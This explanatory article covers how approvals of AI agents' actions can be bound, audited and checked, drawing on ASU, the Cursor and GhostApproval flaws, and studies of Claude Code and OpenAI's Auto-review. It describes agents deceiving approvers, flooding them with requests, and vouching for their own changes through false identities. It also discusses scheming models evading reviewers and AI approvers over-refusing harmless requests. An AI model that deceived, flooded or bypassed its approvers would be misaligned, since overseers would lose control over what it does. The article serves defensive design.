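Whether such an update needs another approval depends on what the person approved. An approval to "click the balloon" still covers the click after the balloon moves. But if the person approved "buy this item for $500" and the price is now $700, the approval no longer covers the purchase, so software should ask again before updating the price.

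Jiang and colleagues suggest that browsers could close the remaining gap by accepting an action with a condition, such as that the button's identity and a digest of its details still match. The browser would act only if the condition held, much as Git can refuse to update a branch that has moved. Browsers offered no general operation of this kind at the time of the study. Some sellers may already accept orders with a maximum price through a programming interface. An agent that can buy this way should send the $600 limit with the order, so that the seller's system checks the price as it completes the sale.

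## Approving an AI agent's individual actions

A $600 limit lets the seller's system enforce the price, but someone still has to decide whether the agent should buy the item. Agents often get that decision through a permission prompt, a message that pauses the agent before an action until a person allows or refuses it. *Approve What, Exactly?* cites a survey in which 15 of 21 production agent systems relied on some form of approval while the agent was running.

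Suppose the billing company also lets its agent pay suppliers. The agent asks to pay $480 to Northgate Hosting for invoice 2291, and a manager clicks "Allow". What the agent can do next depends on how broadly the software applies that approval.

| The click covers | What else the agent may now do | How often the manager sees a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| This one payment | Nothing | Before every payment |
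| The session | Anything its tools permit until the session ends, including payments to other companies | Once per session |
| The payment tool | Pay any amount to anyone | Once, until someone withdraws the permission |
| A class of commands | Anything that fits the description of the class | Once per class |

A class of commands can be narrow or almost unlimited. Permission to run `git status` lets a coding agent see which files have changed. Permission to run any command that starts with `python` lets it run any Python program, which could delete files or send data to another company.

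### Linking an approval to an effect

The effect of an action is the complete change it would make outside the agent. For the invoice, this includes the amount, the currency, the paying and receiving accounts, and the invoice number. "Use the payment tool" doesn't specify an effect, and "pay Northgate" specifies only part of one. Effect binding ties an approval to the complete effect, so changing any part of it invalidates the approval.

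European payment law requires a limited version of this. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2017), a person who pays online normally has to confirm the payment with at least two kinds of proof, such as a password and a phone. This produces an authentication code, and the bank or other payment provider has to make sure that:

- the payer sees the amount and the payee;
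- the code is specific to that amount and that payee;
- any change to either one invalidates the code;
- the provider accepts the code only once.

The regulation's term for the link to the amount and payee is "dynamic linking". Providers also have to protect the information on the payer's screen, since a code linked to one payment doesn't protect a payer who was looking at another. If nobody knows the final amount yet, the payer approves a maximum. For a batch of payments, the code covers the total and the specified payees.

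The EU is replacing the wider law behind this regulation. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its position on October 29, 2026, but the new law was not yet in force when *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) described the vote.

The payee and the amount are most of what matters in a bank transfer, but other actions have more parts. An email has a subject, a body, attachments and perhaps several recipients. In one simulation in *Approve What, Exactly?*, 20% of harmful requests got through when the approver saw only the payee and the amount, compared with 6% when it saw every value. The approver was a program with assumed error rates, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size.

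### A payment from request to execution

*Approve What, Exactly?* describes a complete procedure called Agent Step-Up (ASU). Its main parts come from earlier designs, including one from Microsoft that already ties each approval to the whole action. For the Northgate invoice, it would work like this:

1. **Fix every argument.** The agent sends its request to a gateway, a program on a separate machine that the agent can't control. The gateway refuses any field that the payment tool does not define, puts the request into canonical form and stores it. The request is now for exactly $480.00, from the company's operating account to Northgate's account ending in 7731, for invoice 2291.
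2. **Let trusted software write the description.** The gateway creates an approval card from the stored request and shows every value on it. The agent can add an explanation, but the card displays it in a separate box with a warning that it may be false.
3. **Sign the digest.** The manager reads the card on a phone and confirms it. A passkey, a secret key held on the phone, signs a value computed from the request's digest, an ID for this approval and a random number that the gateway uses only once.
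4. **Execute only the stored request.** The gateway checks the signature and sends the payment it stored at the start. If the agent submits the request again with $4,800 in it, the digests differ and the gateway refuses.
5. **Consume the approval once.** The gateway marks the approval as used before it sends the payment, in a single operation that two requests can't both complete. Paying the invoice again would require a new approval.

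If the connection to the bank fails right after the gateway marks the approval as used, the company may not know whether the payment went through. It should ask the bank before it requests another approval, because an automatic retry could pay Northgate twice.

Two different requests must also never look the same on the card. ASU puts text values in quotation marks, makes invisible characters visible, and lists every recipient in the title. It warns the approver if a long value doesn't fit on the screen.

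The researchers modeled ASU in Tamarin, a program for proving properties of security protocols. They proved that each approval leads to at most one execution, and that the gateway executes a request only if the approver agreed to that exact effect. The second proof depends on three assumptions:

- The approver decides from the card, not from the agent's explanation.
- Only the approver can register the first passkey.
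- The web page that shows the card gives the phone the matching request to sign.

The last assumption is necessary because a passkey signs a value without displaying it, so the page could otherwise show the manager one request and submit another for signing.

The gateway took about 3.5 milliseconds to handle a new request and about 3.4 to check an approval, not counting network delays. The main burden of the process is on the manager's attention.

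### An audit of ten agent runtimes

The researchers also audited ten runtimes, the software frameworks that run agents. They ran nine with a stand-in for the AI model, so that a model's choices could not affect the results, and reviewed the released code of the tenth, OpenClaw. They defined seven properties that a sound approval needs, and the audit covered all except scope integrity.

| Property | What it requires | What the audit found |
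|---|---|---|
| Agent independence | The agent can't produce, answer or reuse the approval | Approval code usually runs inside the agent's own process, so the researchers treated this as a failure of design and did not measure it |
| Effect binding | The software executes exactly what the person approved | Of eight runtimes measured, three passed, one passed in part and four failed |
| Freshness and single use | An approval expires and works at most once | Of seven measured, two passed; in the other five, an approval could work again if the system returned to an earlier saved state |
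| Trusted rendering | Trusted software writes the description, and different effects look different | Runtimes generally leave this to the developer |
| Non-repudiation | An outside party can verify who signed the approval | None of the runtimes provides this, judging from their documented interfaces |
| Scope integrity | A standing permission covers only actions within its signed limits | Outside the audit |
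| Flood resistance | The agent can't win approval by asking many times | None of the seven measured limited the number of requests |

OpenAI's Agents SDK, AutoGen and the Python toolkit for MCP passed the effect-binding test. In LangGraph, Agno, Pydantic AI and CrewAI, the arguments could still change after approval, although the researchers rated CrewAI's gap as minor. An earlier report had listed versions of Agno up to 3.0.9 as affected, but the researchers found the same weakness in 3.1.3, the latest release they tested. A team that upgrades beyond the versions listed as affected should therefore also test that its installation refuses changed arguments.

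These results describe what developers get by default. A team can close several of the gaps by writing its own descriptions from the stored arguments, giving each approval a one-time number, and letting only a trusted service resume a paused agent. The audit also did not cover the proprietary coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Cursor.

### Cursor and approval by name

Outside researchers had already found a binding failure in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. A Cursor project can include configurations for MCP tools, each with a name and a command that Cursor runs on the user's machine. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, reported that Cursor asked the user to approve a configuration the first time it appeared and afterwards recognized it only by name. If someone with access to the project later changed the command, Cursor ran the new one without asking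 for approval.

The CVE Program's entry in the public catalog of vulnerabilities, *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025), lists the flaw as affecting versions up to 1.2.4 and rates its severity 7.2 out of 10. Cursor released version 1.3 on July 29, 2025, without mentioning the flaw in the release notes. Charikov and colleagues confirmed that any change to a configuration, even an added space, now brings up a new prompt. Asking again over a space will sometimes waste a user's time, but people don't edit these configurations often.

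### GhostApproval and the wrong file name

Binding does not help if the description is wrong. In July 2026, the security company Wiz published *GhostApproval*, a report on six AI coding assistants: Amazon Q Developer, Claude Code, Augment, Cursor, Google Antigravity and Windsurf. A file name inside a project can be a link to a file elsewhere on the computer. In several of these products, the prompt showed the name inside the project, but the assistant changed the linked file. The user's approval of a change to a project file did not cover a sensitive file outside the project.

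In Claude Code, the model identified the real target in its written reasoning, but the approval prompt did not show it. Amazon Q and Windsurf changed the file first and then offered to undo the change, and Augment did not ask for approval at all.

Wiz recommends that an assistant find the real file before it writes the prompt, warn the user if that file is outside the project, and change nothing until the user agrees. Amazon, Google and Cursor released fixes between May and June 2026. Augment and Windsurf had acknowledged the reports but had not released fixes by July 8. Mascellino (2026), in *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants*, advised users of those two assistants to watch for updates.

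Anthropic rejected the report as "outside our current threat model". It reasoned that users confirm that they trust a folder before Claude Code starts work there, and that in this case they had also approved the edit. Wiz replied that informed consent requires accurate information, so a user who sees the wrong file name can't make a meaningful decision.

Anthropic is right that someone who trusts a harmful folder is exposed to dangers that no prompt can cover. But its argument about the second approval is weak, because the user agreed to a change in a different file. A user who trusts a folder also may not know where each link inside it leads.

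The two companies also disagree about when Claude Code began warning users about such links. On July 7, Anthropic told Wiz that the warning had been in place since version 2.1.32, released on February 5, nine days before Wiz submitted its report. Wiz lists the later version 2.1.42 as affected and says that versions from 2.1.173 onward give the warning. Wiz doesn't explain the discrepancy in its report.

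A digest alone would not have prevented this mistake. If the gateway computed the digest from the name in the prompt, the name would still match when the assistant wrote to the wrong file. The canonical form has to contain the file's real location, so ASU follows links before computing the digest, provided the gateway runs on the machine that holds the files.

### How much the trusted card helped

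*Approve What, Exactly?* tested ASU with AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which an agent works on ordinary tasks while someone else tries to redirect it. The test replayed 609 combinations of a user's task and a harmful request. Each time, the agent claimed to be doing the user's task while requesting the harmful action.

When the approver saw only the agent's description, the harmful action succeeded 54% of the time. With a card written by the gateway, that fell to 3%. All the remaining successes were actions the company's policy would have allowed without approval, such as opening a web page.

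The approver here was a program that compared the card with the user's task and never overlooked a difference, so 0.03 is close to the best possible result. A second simulated approver believed the agent's explanation whenever the card included one. For that approver, the card made no difference, and the rate stayed at 0.54. Removing the explanation from the card lowered the rate to 0.05. A company that doesn't know how its staff read these cards should probably hide the explanation by default.

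Some companies already let a language model answer approval prompts in place of a person. The researchers gave 15 models from nine vendors 23 harmful requests and 11 harmless ones that could look suspicious. The models caught 30% of the harmful requests when they read the agent's descriptions and 98% when they read the cards. In one example, the agent asked to send a report to the user's boss with a hidden copy to an outsider, but its description mentioned only the boss. All 15 models approved the request when they read the description and refused it when they read the card.

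The models also refused 16% of the harmless requests when they saw the card, and none when they saw the agent's description. Most of these refusals came from a flaw in the test. To avoid real messages, the researchers had used placeholder text such as "report placeholder", and the models objected to it in 88 of the 103 refusals. Without those 88 refusals, the rate would have been about 2%.

The difference matters because most requests are harmless. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are harmful. A model that catches 98% of them stops nearly all ten. If it also refuses 16% of the other 990, it blocks about 158 legitimate actions. At a 2% refusal rate, it would block about 20. Ordinary requests would probably cause fewer refusals than the borderline ones in the test, but a company should measure the refusal rate on its own requests before relying on a model.

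One of the two negative results the researchers reported was that a second device added no measurable benefit. Showing the same card on the computer where the agent runs gave the same result as the phone in 137 of 140 comparisons, and the other three differed for an unrelated reason. This was almost inevitable, because none of the tests tampered with that computer's display. A phone still makes sense if the computer might be compromised, or if the company needs a signature it can show to an outside party later.

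The other negative result is that limiting requests only partly protects against an agent that floods the approver with them. ASU allows only one open request per session and locks the agent out after three refusals. Without such limits, an agent that kept asking always got approval from a simulated approver who sometimes missed details. With them, it still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time. The limits reduce the number of chances the agent gets, but the approver can still miss details in the remaining requests.

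No people took part in any of these tests. The researchers chose the simulated approvers' error rates themselves and make no claim about how often a real manager would notice a false description.

### What people do with prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of how often people refuse dangerous commands. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company to work on coding tasks in a test environment. Each session included one permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command, which the system would not have run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts.

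Most testers failed to catch the dangerous command, even though it was in plain view and the description was accurate. ASU's proof relies on the approver deciding from the card, and this result undermines that assumption. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than a manager spending the company's money, so people may catch more dangerous commands in real use. Even so, a company should not count on a person to catch a dangerous request among dozens of routine ones.

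Anthropic reports that in normal use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. A plan is a bigger decision and comes up less often, which may be why people examine it more closely. But they may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so the two rates aren't directly comparable as measures of vigilance.

Anthropic's answer is auto mode, in which an automated check reviews each action and blocks risky ones. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the study. Anthropic sells the product and organized the comparison, but that probably doesn't explain such a large difference. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

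### Why people want standing permissions

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* points out that nobody can start a large task and walk away if the agent asks for approval before every command and edit. Constantly clicking through prompts also leads to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two ways to avoid the prompts. People can run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do little damage, but a sandbox takes effort to set up for each new task. They can also turn the prompts off, which is unsafe in most situations.

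Many people choose a standing permission instead, usually a broad one. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, according to Anthropic. Five percent allowed every command, and another 43% had rules for programs such as Python, which allow nearly as much. 62% of users had skipped the prompts entirely or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. Auto mode now ignores the broadest rules because they would let commands bypass its check.

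Asking for fewer approvals can be safer if the right prompts remain. *Approve What, Exactly?* simulated approvers who became more careless with each prompt. Harmful requests succeeded 35% of the time when every action required approval, 62% when none did, and 31% when only amounts and new payees did. But in the last case, most of the harmful requests that succeeded involved actions that no longer required approval, and the ranking of these policies depends on how quickly approvers are assumed to tire. The simulation supports choosing prompts carefully, but it doesn't show which ones to drop.

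### Limiting a standing permission

European payment law also has rules for standing permissions. The European Commission lets providers skip the full authentication in several cases, including these:

| Case | What still needs full authentication | What can go ahead without it |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted payees | Creating or changing the list of payees | Payments to anyone on the list |
| Recurring payments | Setting up or changing the series, and the first payment | Later payments of the same amount to the same payee |
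| Small online payments | The next payment after the limit | Payments of up to €30, as long as the earlier ones since the last full authentication total no more than €100 or number no more than five |

A provider can always ask for approval anyway. The rule for trusted payees is the least suitable one to copy for an AI agent because it doesn't limit the payment amount. If Northgate were on the trusted-payee list and the agent misread the invoice as $48,000, the payment would need no further approval.

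Read literally, the limits in the rule for small payments count only earlier payments. A provider that uses the €100 limit could let through four payments of €30, totaling €120, because the first three come to only €90. A provider that uses the five-payment limit could let through six, totaling €180. A company that wants a firm ceiling should also count the payment it is about to make.

ASU's standing permissions are stricter. When the manager approves a card and ticks "allow similar", the gateway, not the agent, writes the permission. Only the amount and free text can vary, up to a maximum amount and a maximum length. Recipients, accounts, file locations and web addresses can never vary. Each permission applies to one tool and one session and has a maximum number of uses, a maximum total and an expiry time.

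Northgate's bill arrives monthly and varies a little, so the billing company would need a permission that outlasts one session. It might allow:

- **Scope:** payments from the operating account to Northgate's account ending in 7731, up to $500 each.
- **Count:** three payments.
- **Total:** $1,200.
- **Expiry:** 90 days.

The scope keeps the money from going to anyone else, and the count limits how many payments the agent can make. Three payments of $500 would come to $1,500, so the total is the tighter limit on the amount. The expiry date makes someone reconsider the permission, which matters if the company switches to another host and forgets to withdraw it.

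These limits apply to one supplier. With similar permissions for 20 suppliers, the agent could spend $24,000 without another prompt, although each permission allows at most $1,200. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* and identified limits on accumulated actions as one of the two main unresolved gaps. They also argue that software should decide on each action as it happens, without relying on broad trust given in advance. A standing permission can meet that requirement if the gateway checks every payment against the limits and keeps a running total across all permissions.

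ASU has such an overall limit. By default, it asks for a new approval once a user's agents have taken five actions or spent $200 within ten minutes. Actions that only read data don't count, and no standing permission can replace the new approval. The billing company would need a higher spending limit, because one Northgate invoice exceeds $200.

Standing permissions also make a careless click more harmful, because that click approves later uses too. In one of the ASU tests, the agent tried to use a permission for a different recipient. When the approver read the cards but sometimes missed a detail, offering standing permissions lowered the attempt's success rate from 0.20 to 0.00, because the gateway enforced the original recipient. When the approver often clicked without reading, it raised the rate from 0.30 to 0.70. The company should therefore make a standing permission harder to grant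 than a single payment, for example by requiring a second manager's approval. It should apply the same requirement to changes to the limits or the list of suppliers.

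## Keeping approvals out of the agent's control

A second manager's approval protects the company only if the agent can't supply it. If the agent could use that manager's account or edit the list of people who may approve, its payment would go through with a valid signature and a complete record.

Accountants deal with this problem through separation of duties, which means dividing a task so that no party can complete it alone. For example, the clerk who enters invoices does not also sign the checks. In software, the powers to divide are proposing a change, approving it, writing the approval record, changing the rules and deploying the result. Companies easily overlook a sixth power, managing accounts, which lets whoever has it grant the other five.

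| Power | Who has it at the billing company | What the agent could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Propose a change | The agent and all developers | Its job |
| Approve the change | A payments developer who neither wrote it nor instructed the agent | Accept its own work |
| Write the approval record | The approver signs it, and the review service stores it | Record an approval that nobody gave |
| Change the rules | Two members of the security team, acting together | Remove the requirement for a payments reviewer |
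| Deploy | The deployment system, after checking the record | Ship revision B without the check |
| Manage accounts and keys | The IT administrator | Give itself any of the other powers |

An agent that can propose changes needs only one more of these powers to get unreviewed code into production. The agent can still request a deployment, as long as the deployment system looks up the approval record and compares the digests itself.

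People can share powers more freely. A company with eight developers is too small to give each power to a different department, and it doesn't have to. Each developer can propose changes and approve colleagues' changes, as long as the software stops them from approving their own.

### Two accounts under one party's control

Review software counts accounts, but the protection depends on who controls them. Let *C*(*a*) be the set of parties who can act through account *a*. It includes the account's owner, anyone who has its password or key, and anyone who can reset them. For an automated account, it also includes whoever can change its code or instructions. Requiring approval from two accounts, *a* and *b*, stops every party acting alone only if the two sets have no member in common:

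*C*(*a*) ∩ *C*(*b*) = ∅

The author account for Tuesday's commit is the agent's. The agent, the developer who instructs it and the IT administrator can all act through that account. If the same developer approves the commit, the developer and the administrator each control both the author's and the approver's accounts. If a payments developer approves it instead, only the administrator controls both. This protects the company against the agent and the developer who instructs it, but not against the administrator.

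An agent's control over its own approvals can be hard to see. For example, an agent running on a developer's laptop may be able to use the developer's GitHub login, in which case an approval from that account no longer shows that a person approved anything. MewDesign's shared account raises the same problem. Having a second AI agent approve from its own account doesn't help if the first agent can rewrite the second agent's instructions.

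According to its *Incident Report*, the UK AI Security Institute ran a test in July 2026 in which an agent used false identities to vouch for its own change to an outside project. A person who read the change rejected it. A company should count approvals only from accounts it has linked to specific people, and it should recheck those links when someone joins, leaves or changes jobs.

### Credentials, logs and rules

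The agent should have its own account, with a short-lived key that lets it push to its own branches and open pull requests. The keys that sign approvals should be kept where the agent can't use them, such as on the approver's phone.

An append-only log exposes later edits and deletions, but it can't show an event that nobody recorded. The program that carries out a step should therefore write the log entry for it. The review service should record approvals, and the deployment system should record launches. If the agent writes "approved by the payments team" in a commit message, software should treat this as ordinary text.

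Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, recommends treating everything an agent produces as untrusted, including its reasoning and the transcript of its work. The systems that record and display this material therefore need the same protection as other critical security systems. A reviewer might otherwise mistake the agent's text for a message from the review service, and logs are useful as evidence only as long as agents can't alter them. Rein found that current AI systems were still relatively bad at hiding misbehavior from human reviewers, and that recent incidents had left plenty of evidence in logs.

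The company should keep its rules in a separate repository that the agent can read but not change. The repository should contain everything that can affect a verdict, including the list of approvers, the limits on standing permissions and the instructions for any AI reviewer. The agent may suggest an edit, but people have to approve it under the rules already in force. Otherwise a change could remove the requirement that would have blocked it.

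None of this fully protects the company from its own administrators. An administrator could lower the number of required approvals, take over an approver's account by resetting it, or replace the software that checks signatures. The company can require two administrators for such changes, tell all approvers about them, and keep the log in a system that other people run. But two administrators can still collude, and emergencies sometimes force a company to let one act alone.

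A compromised reviewer is harder to detect. If an attacker takes over the payments developer's account and phone, or the developer acts in bad faith, the approval is technically genuine, so the signature, log and policy checks all pass. The company can limit the damage by letting that account approve only payments code, not deploy or change the rules, and by requiring another approval for the riskiest changes. Once it discovers the problem, it can use the log to find and revoke every approval from the account since the takeover, along with any later approvals that relied on them.

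### OpenAI's Auto-review

In April 2026, OpenAI released Auto-review, which lets an AI model instead of a person answer approval requests from its coding agent, Codex. By default, Codex works in a sandbox where it can read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run local commands, but can't use the network. It needs the user's approval to do anything else.

With Auto-review, a separate Codex agent answers these requests after considering what the user wants, the environment, the security policy and the likely effects. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains that training the main agent to finish tasks creates pressure to treat an approval as one more obstacle. The reviewing agent only has to decide whether an action should run.

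OpenAI gives an example of 10,000 actions from its own use of Codex. It calls the numbers illustrative because they depend on the tasks and the sandbox settings.

| What happened | Number of actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Auto-review approved the request | 713 |
| Auto-review refused, and Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| Auto-review refused, and Codex stopped to ask the user | 3 |

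Without Auto-review, Codex would have interrupted a person for all 720 requests. With it, Codex interrupted someone three times.

OpenAI used artificial cases to test recall, the share of harmful requests that Auto-review refused. Recall was 90.3% for overeager actions, in which the agent goes beyond what the user wanted by transferring data, weakening security or doing something irreversible. For prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material that the agent reads, recall was 99.3% on attempts to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. It fell to 90.2% when OpenAI included destructive deletions and tampering with data. Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review allowed the missed cases mostly because it rated them as not serious enough to block, and that OpenAI's researchers often agreed with the rating.

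### What the approval rate leaves out

Auto-review approved 713 of 720 requests, or 99%, but that rate alone isn't enough to tell whether it was careless. If exactly seven requests were harmful and Auto-review refused those seven, it made no mistakes. A reviewer that refused seven requests at random would have the same approval rate.

OpenAI found that Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had already approved. The figure shows that Auto-review rarely refuses requests that users would approve, but it doesn't measure how often Auto-review would approve requests that users would refuse.

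If 1,000 harmful requests resembled OpenAI's overeager cases, a 90.3% catch rate would stop about 903 and let 97 through. The harm would depend on the requests, since 97 unnecessary uploads of public files would do far less damage than 97 deleted databases. Real cases may be easier or harder to recognize than the artificial ones.

Now suppose that one request in 1,000 is harmful, so 1,000 harmful requests come with 999,000 harmless ones. If the reviewer catches 90.3% of the harmful requests and refuses 0.9% of the harmless ones (about 9,000), it approves 99.0% of all requests. A reviewer that approved everything would have an approval rate only one percentage point higher, but it would let all 1,000 harmful requests through. A company therefore needs to measure missed harmful requests and unnecessary refusals separately.

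Auto-review's misses matter more when an agent can make repeated requests. After more than half of refusals, Codex finds an acceptable solution, as OpenAI intends. But if an agent tried three different ways to reach the same harmful result, and Auto-review had an independent 90.3% chance of catching each attempt, at least one would succeed 26% of the time. OpenAI stops the agent automatically after repeated refusals.

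Human approvers may do much worse, as most testers did in Anthropic's study of permission prompts. The study used different cases, so the results aren't directly comparable, but a company shouldn't assume that replacing Auto-review with a tired person would be safer.

Auto-review also checks only requests to leave the sandbox. The billing agent's edit to the retry code on Tuesday was an ordinary change to a project file inside the sandbox, so auto-review would not have checked it. It might have checked the request to push the commit, but that would not have settled whether the service should retry declined cards, so the company would still need code review.

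Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not guarantee security, because OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands. They also say it does not protect against scheming, in which a model strategically hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look harmless, or act inside the sandbox, where Auto-review does not check its actions. Researchers in a separate field, AI control, plan for models that may work against their overseers.

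### Whether an AI reviewer is independent

Auto-review keeps the decision away from the agent requesting approval, but it doesn't ensure that the reviewer's errors are independent of that agent's. Both are Codex agents, so they may overlook the same problem. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes using one frontier agent to monitor another as typical.

Suppose two AI reviewers each miss 97 of 1,000 harmful requests, and the company blocks a request if either one refuses it. The number that gets past both depends on how far their mistakes overlap:

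| How the mistakes overlap | Harmful requests that both miss |
|---|---|
| The mistakes are independent | About 9 |
| The second reviewer misses half of what the first missed | About 49 |
| Both miss exactly the same requests | 97 |

In the last case, the second reviewer adds cost and a second approval to the record, but no protection.

Research on language models suggests that their errors are likely to overlap considerably. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same provider or with the same architecture tended to make more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different providers. A reviewer model from another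 company is therefore probably better than a second copy of the same model, but less independent than one might expect.

Models may also judge similar models too kindly. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found that models acting as judges favored models whose mistakes resembled their own, and that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as their capabilities increased.

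Neither study measured how often AI reviewers miss the same bug in a pull request, and both used models that have since been surpassed. The most relevant example is the email with a hidden copy in *Approve What, Exactly?*. It fooled every model until the models saw the actual recipients, so choosing a different vendor would have made no difference.

The billing company can make its checks more independent by having them work in different ways. An AI reviewer can read the complete change without the agent's explanation, ordinary code can enforce a limit on card retries, and a payments developer can decide whether retries are acceptable at all. These checks can still share a weakness, such as relying on the same incomplete list of changed files.

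The company can also measure how often two AI reviewers miss the same defects. It could give both reviewers 200 test changes with known defects, in an environment that can't affect customers. If the first misses 20 and the second also misses 12 of those, the pair misses 6%. Independent reviewers that each missed 10% would together miss 1%. The company should repeat the measurement when either model changes.

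### How far outsiders can judge

A company that buys an AI agent usually has to rely on what the developer discloses about its safeguards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists pull request reviews and sandboxing among its "blocking interventions". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report's section on misalignment, which concerns models that pursue aims their developers did not intend.

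For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report, and they called their review "relatively lightweight". They could judge Anthropic's reasoning and its account of the safeguards, but did not test the safeguards. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July 2026, but they attributed the low risk mainly to the limits of the models' capabilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards or training.

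They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic had the right to redact the review or prevent its publication. It redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. That supports the credibility of this review, but if a developer blocked a review's publication, the public might never learn that the review had taken place.

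Giving evaluators more access doesn't always let them publish more evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much more internal information to study how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe which important evidence was missing. The assessment was about research speed, not approval systems, but an outside audit of approvals could face the same conflict.

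Auto-review is easier to examine because OpenAI has published its code, so a company can run it on its own test cases. The company still can't check the 99.1% approval rate, because the requests behind that figure come from OpenAI's internal work.

The billing company can learn more about its own safeguards than about its suppliers'. It could ask an outside tester to use the agent's account in a copy of the system and try to use each of the five powers the agent should not have. Every attempt should fail and leave an entry in the log. The company should repeat the test whenever it changes the agent's permissions or gives the agent a new tool.

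## Checking afterwards that what runs is what was approved

The outside tester can find out whether the agent could get around the safeguards today, but not whether the programs already on the company's servers went through them. A deployment gate checks programs at launch, but staff may have overridden it in an emergency, or someone may have changed a file on a server since. An audit looks for such cases by starting with what is running and working back to the approval:

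1. **List what is running.** Ask the servers which programs, settings and AI models they are using. Compare the answers with the deployment log and with a record that nobody in the deployment process controls, such as the hosting company's bill.
2. **Recompute the digests.** Use the files on the server, not their version labels.
3. **Trace each item.** The program's digest leads to its provenance, the provenance names a source revision, and the revision leads to an approval record.
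4. **Check the approval.** Confirm that it was valid for that revision, context and policy at the time of launch, and that nobody has revoked it since.
5. **Sort the mismatches by cause.** The repair depends on which link is broken.
6. **Find everything that relied on a faulty approval.** Revoke it or review it again.

| What the auditor finds | Possible causes | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The program has no provenance | Somebody built it by hand, or the company lost the record | Rebuild it from approved source and replace it |
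| The source revision has no approval | An emergency fix, or a gate that failed | Review the revision now and record the exception |
| The approval covers an earlier revision | A late commit, like Tuesday's | Review the difference |
| Somebody has revoked the approval since launch | The gate checks only at launch | Replace the program, or record why it may keep running |
| The file on the server doesn't match its provenance | A manual repair, a damaged disk or a break-in | Keep a copy as evidence and investigate before replacing it |

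The last case needs the most care because a colleague's hurried repair and an attacker's change can look identical in the digests. Reinstalling the approved program right away may destroy the evidence needed to tell them apart.

Suppose the audit finds that Monday's developer overlooked an error in how revision A rounds refunds. The payments reviewer approved revision B against A, and five more changes followed, each reviewed against the version before it. Six later approvals therefore rely on the faulty approval of A, as do the programs built from those revisions and any stored check results that assumed A was correct.

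The auditor can find them all only if each record names the earlier records it relied on. Those links point backward, so the company also needs an index of the later records that cite each one. The auditor follows the index until no new records turn up. Without the links, the company has to treat everything since Monday as suspect.

Revoking all seven approvals could leave the company with no approved version to run. The company could instead keep the service running under a recorded exception while a reviewer corrects the refund code, and then renew the later approvals for changes unrelated to refunds.

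### Rebuilding from source

The TanStack releases showed that a program can have valid provenance that names the right source and still contain code that isn't in that source. Another party can check whether the program matches its source by building it again from the same source and comparing the results.

Checking that the running program came from the approved source works best with a reproducible build, in which anyone with the same source, build environment and instructions can produce a bit-for-bit identical copy. If an independent rebuild matches the running program, the program came from that source, unless the same fault or attacker affected both builds. A match does not show that the source is safe or that anyone approved it.

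A mismatch often has an innocent cause. In *Reproducing Debian in the real world*, a talk about a widely used version of the Linux operating system, Levsen (2026) says timestamps are by far the most common cause, followed by build paths, the names of the folders in which the build ran. A program that stores its build time will differ with every build. *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* (2025), a study of the Nix software collection, attributes about 15% of failures to embedded build dates. Developers can remove many such differences by using a fixed date and sorting files in a fixed order.

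How often builds match depends heavily on the software. Levsen reports figures for Debian, and the Reproducible Builds project's June report (2026) has newer ones for Nix. Benedetti and colleagues tested 4,000 packages from each of several programming languages' registries, according to *reproducible builds in language package managers* (2026). In *No Snake Oil*, Dietrich and White (2026) studied popular packages from PyPI, Python's main registry.

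| Software | Share that matches | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|---|
| Debian's next release, on ordinary PC processors | 97.2% | The distributed package and a rebuild under the recorded conditions |
| Nix | Up to 93% in 2024 | Past packages and their rebuilds |
| npm (JavaScript) and Cargo (Rust) | 100% | Two builds at different times, in different time zones and with files in a different order |
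| PyPI (Python) | 12.2% | The same |
| Maven (Java) | 2.1% | The same |
| RubyGems (Ruby) | 0% | The same |
| Popular PyPI releases | 15.4% or 19.1%, depending on the rebuilding tool | The published package and a successful rebuild |

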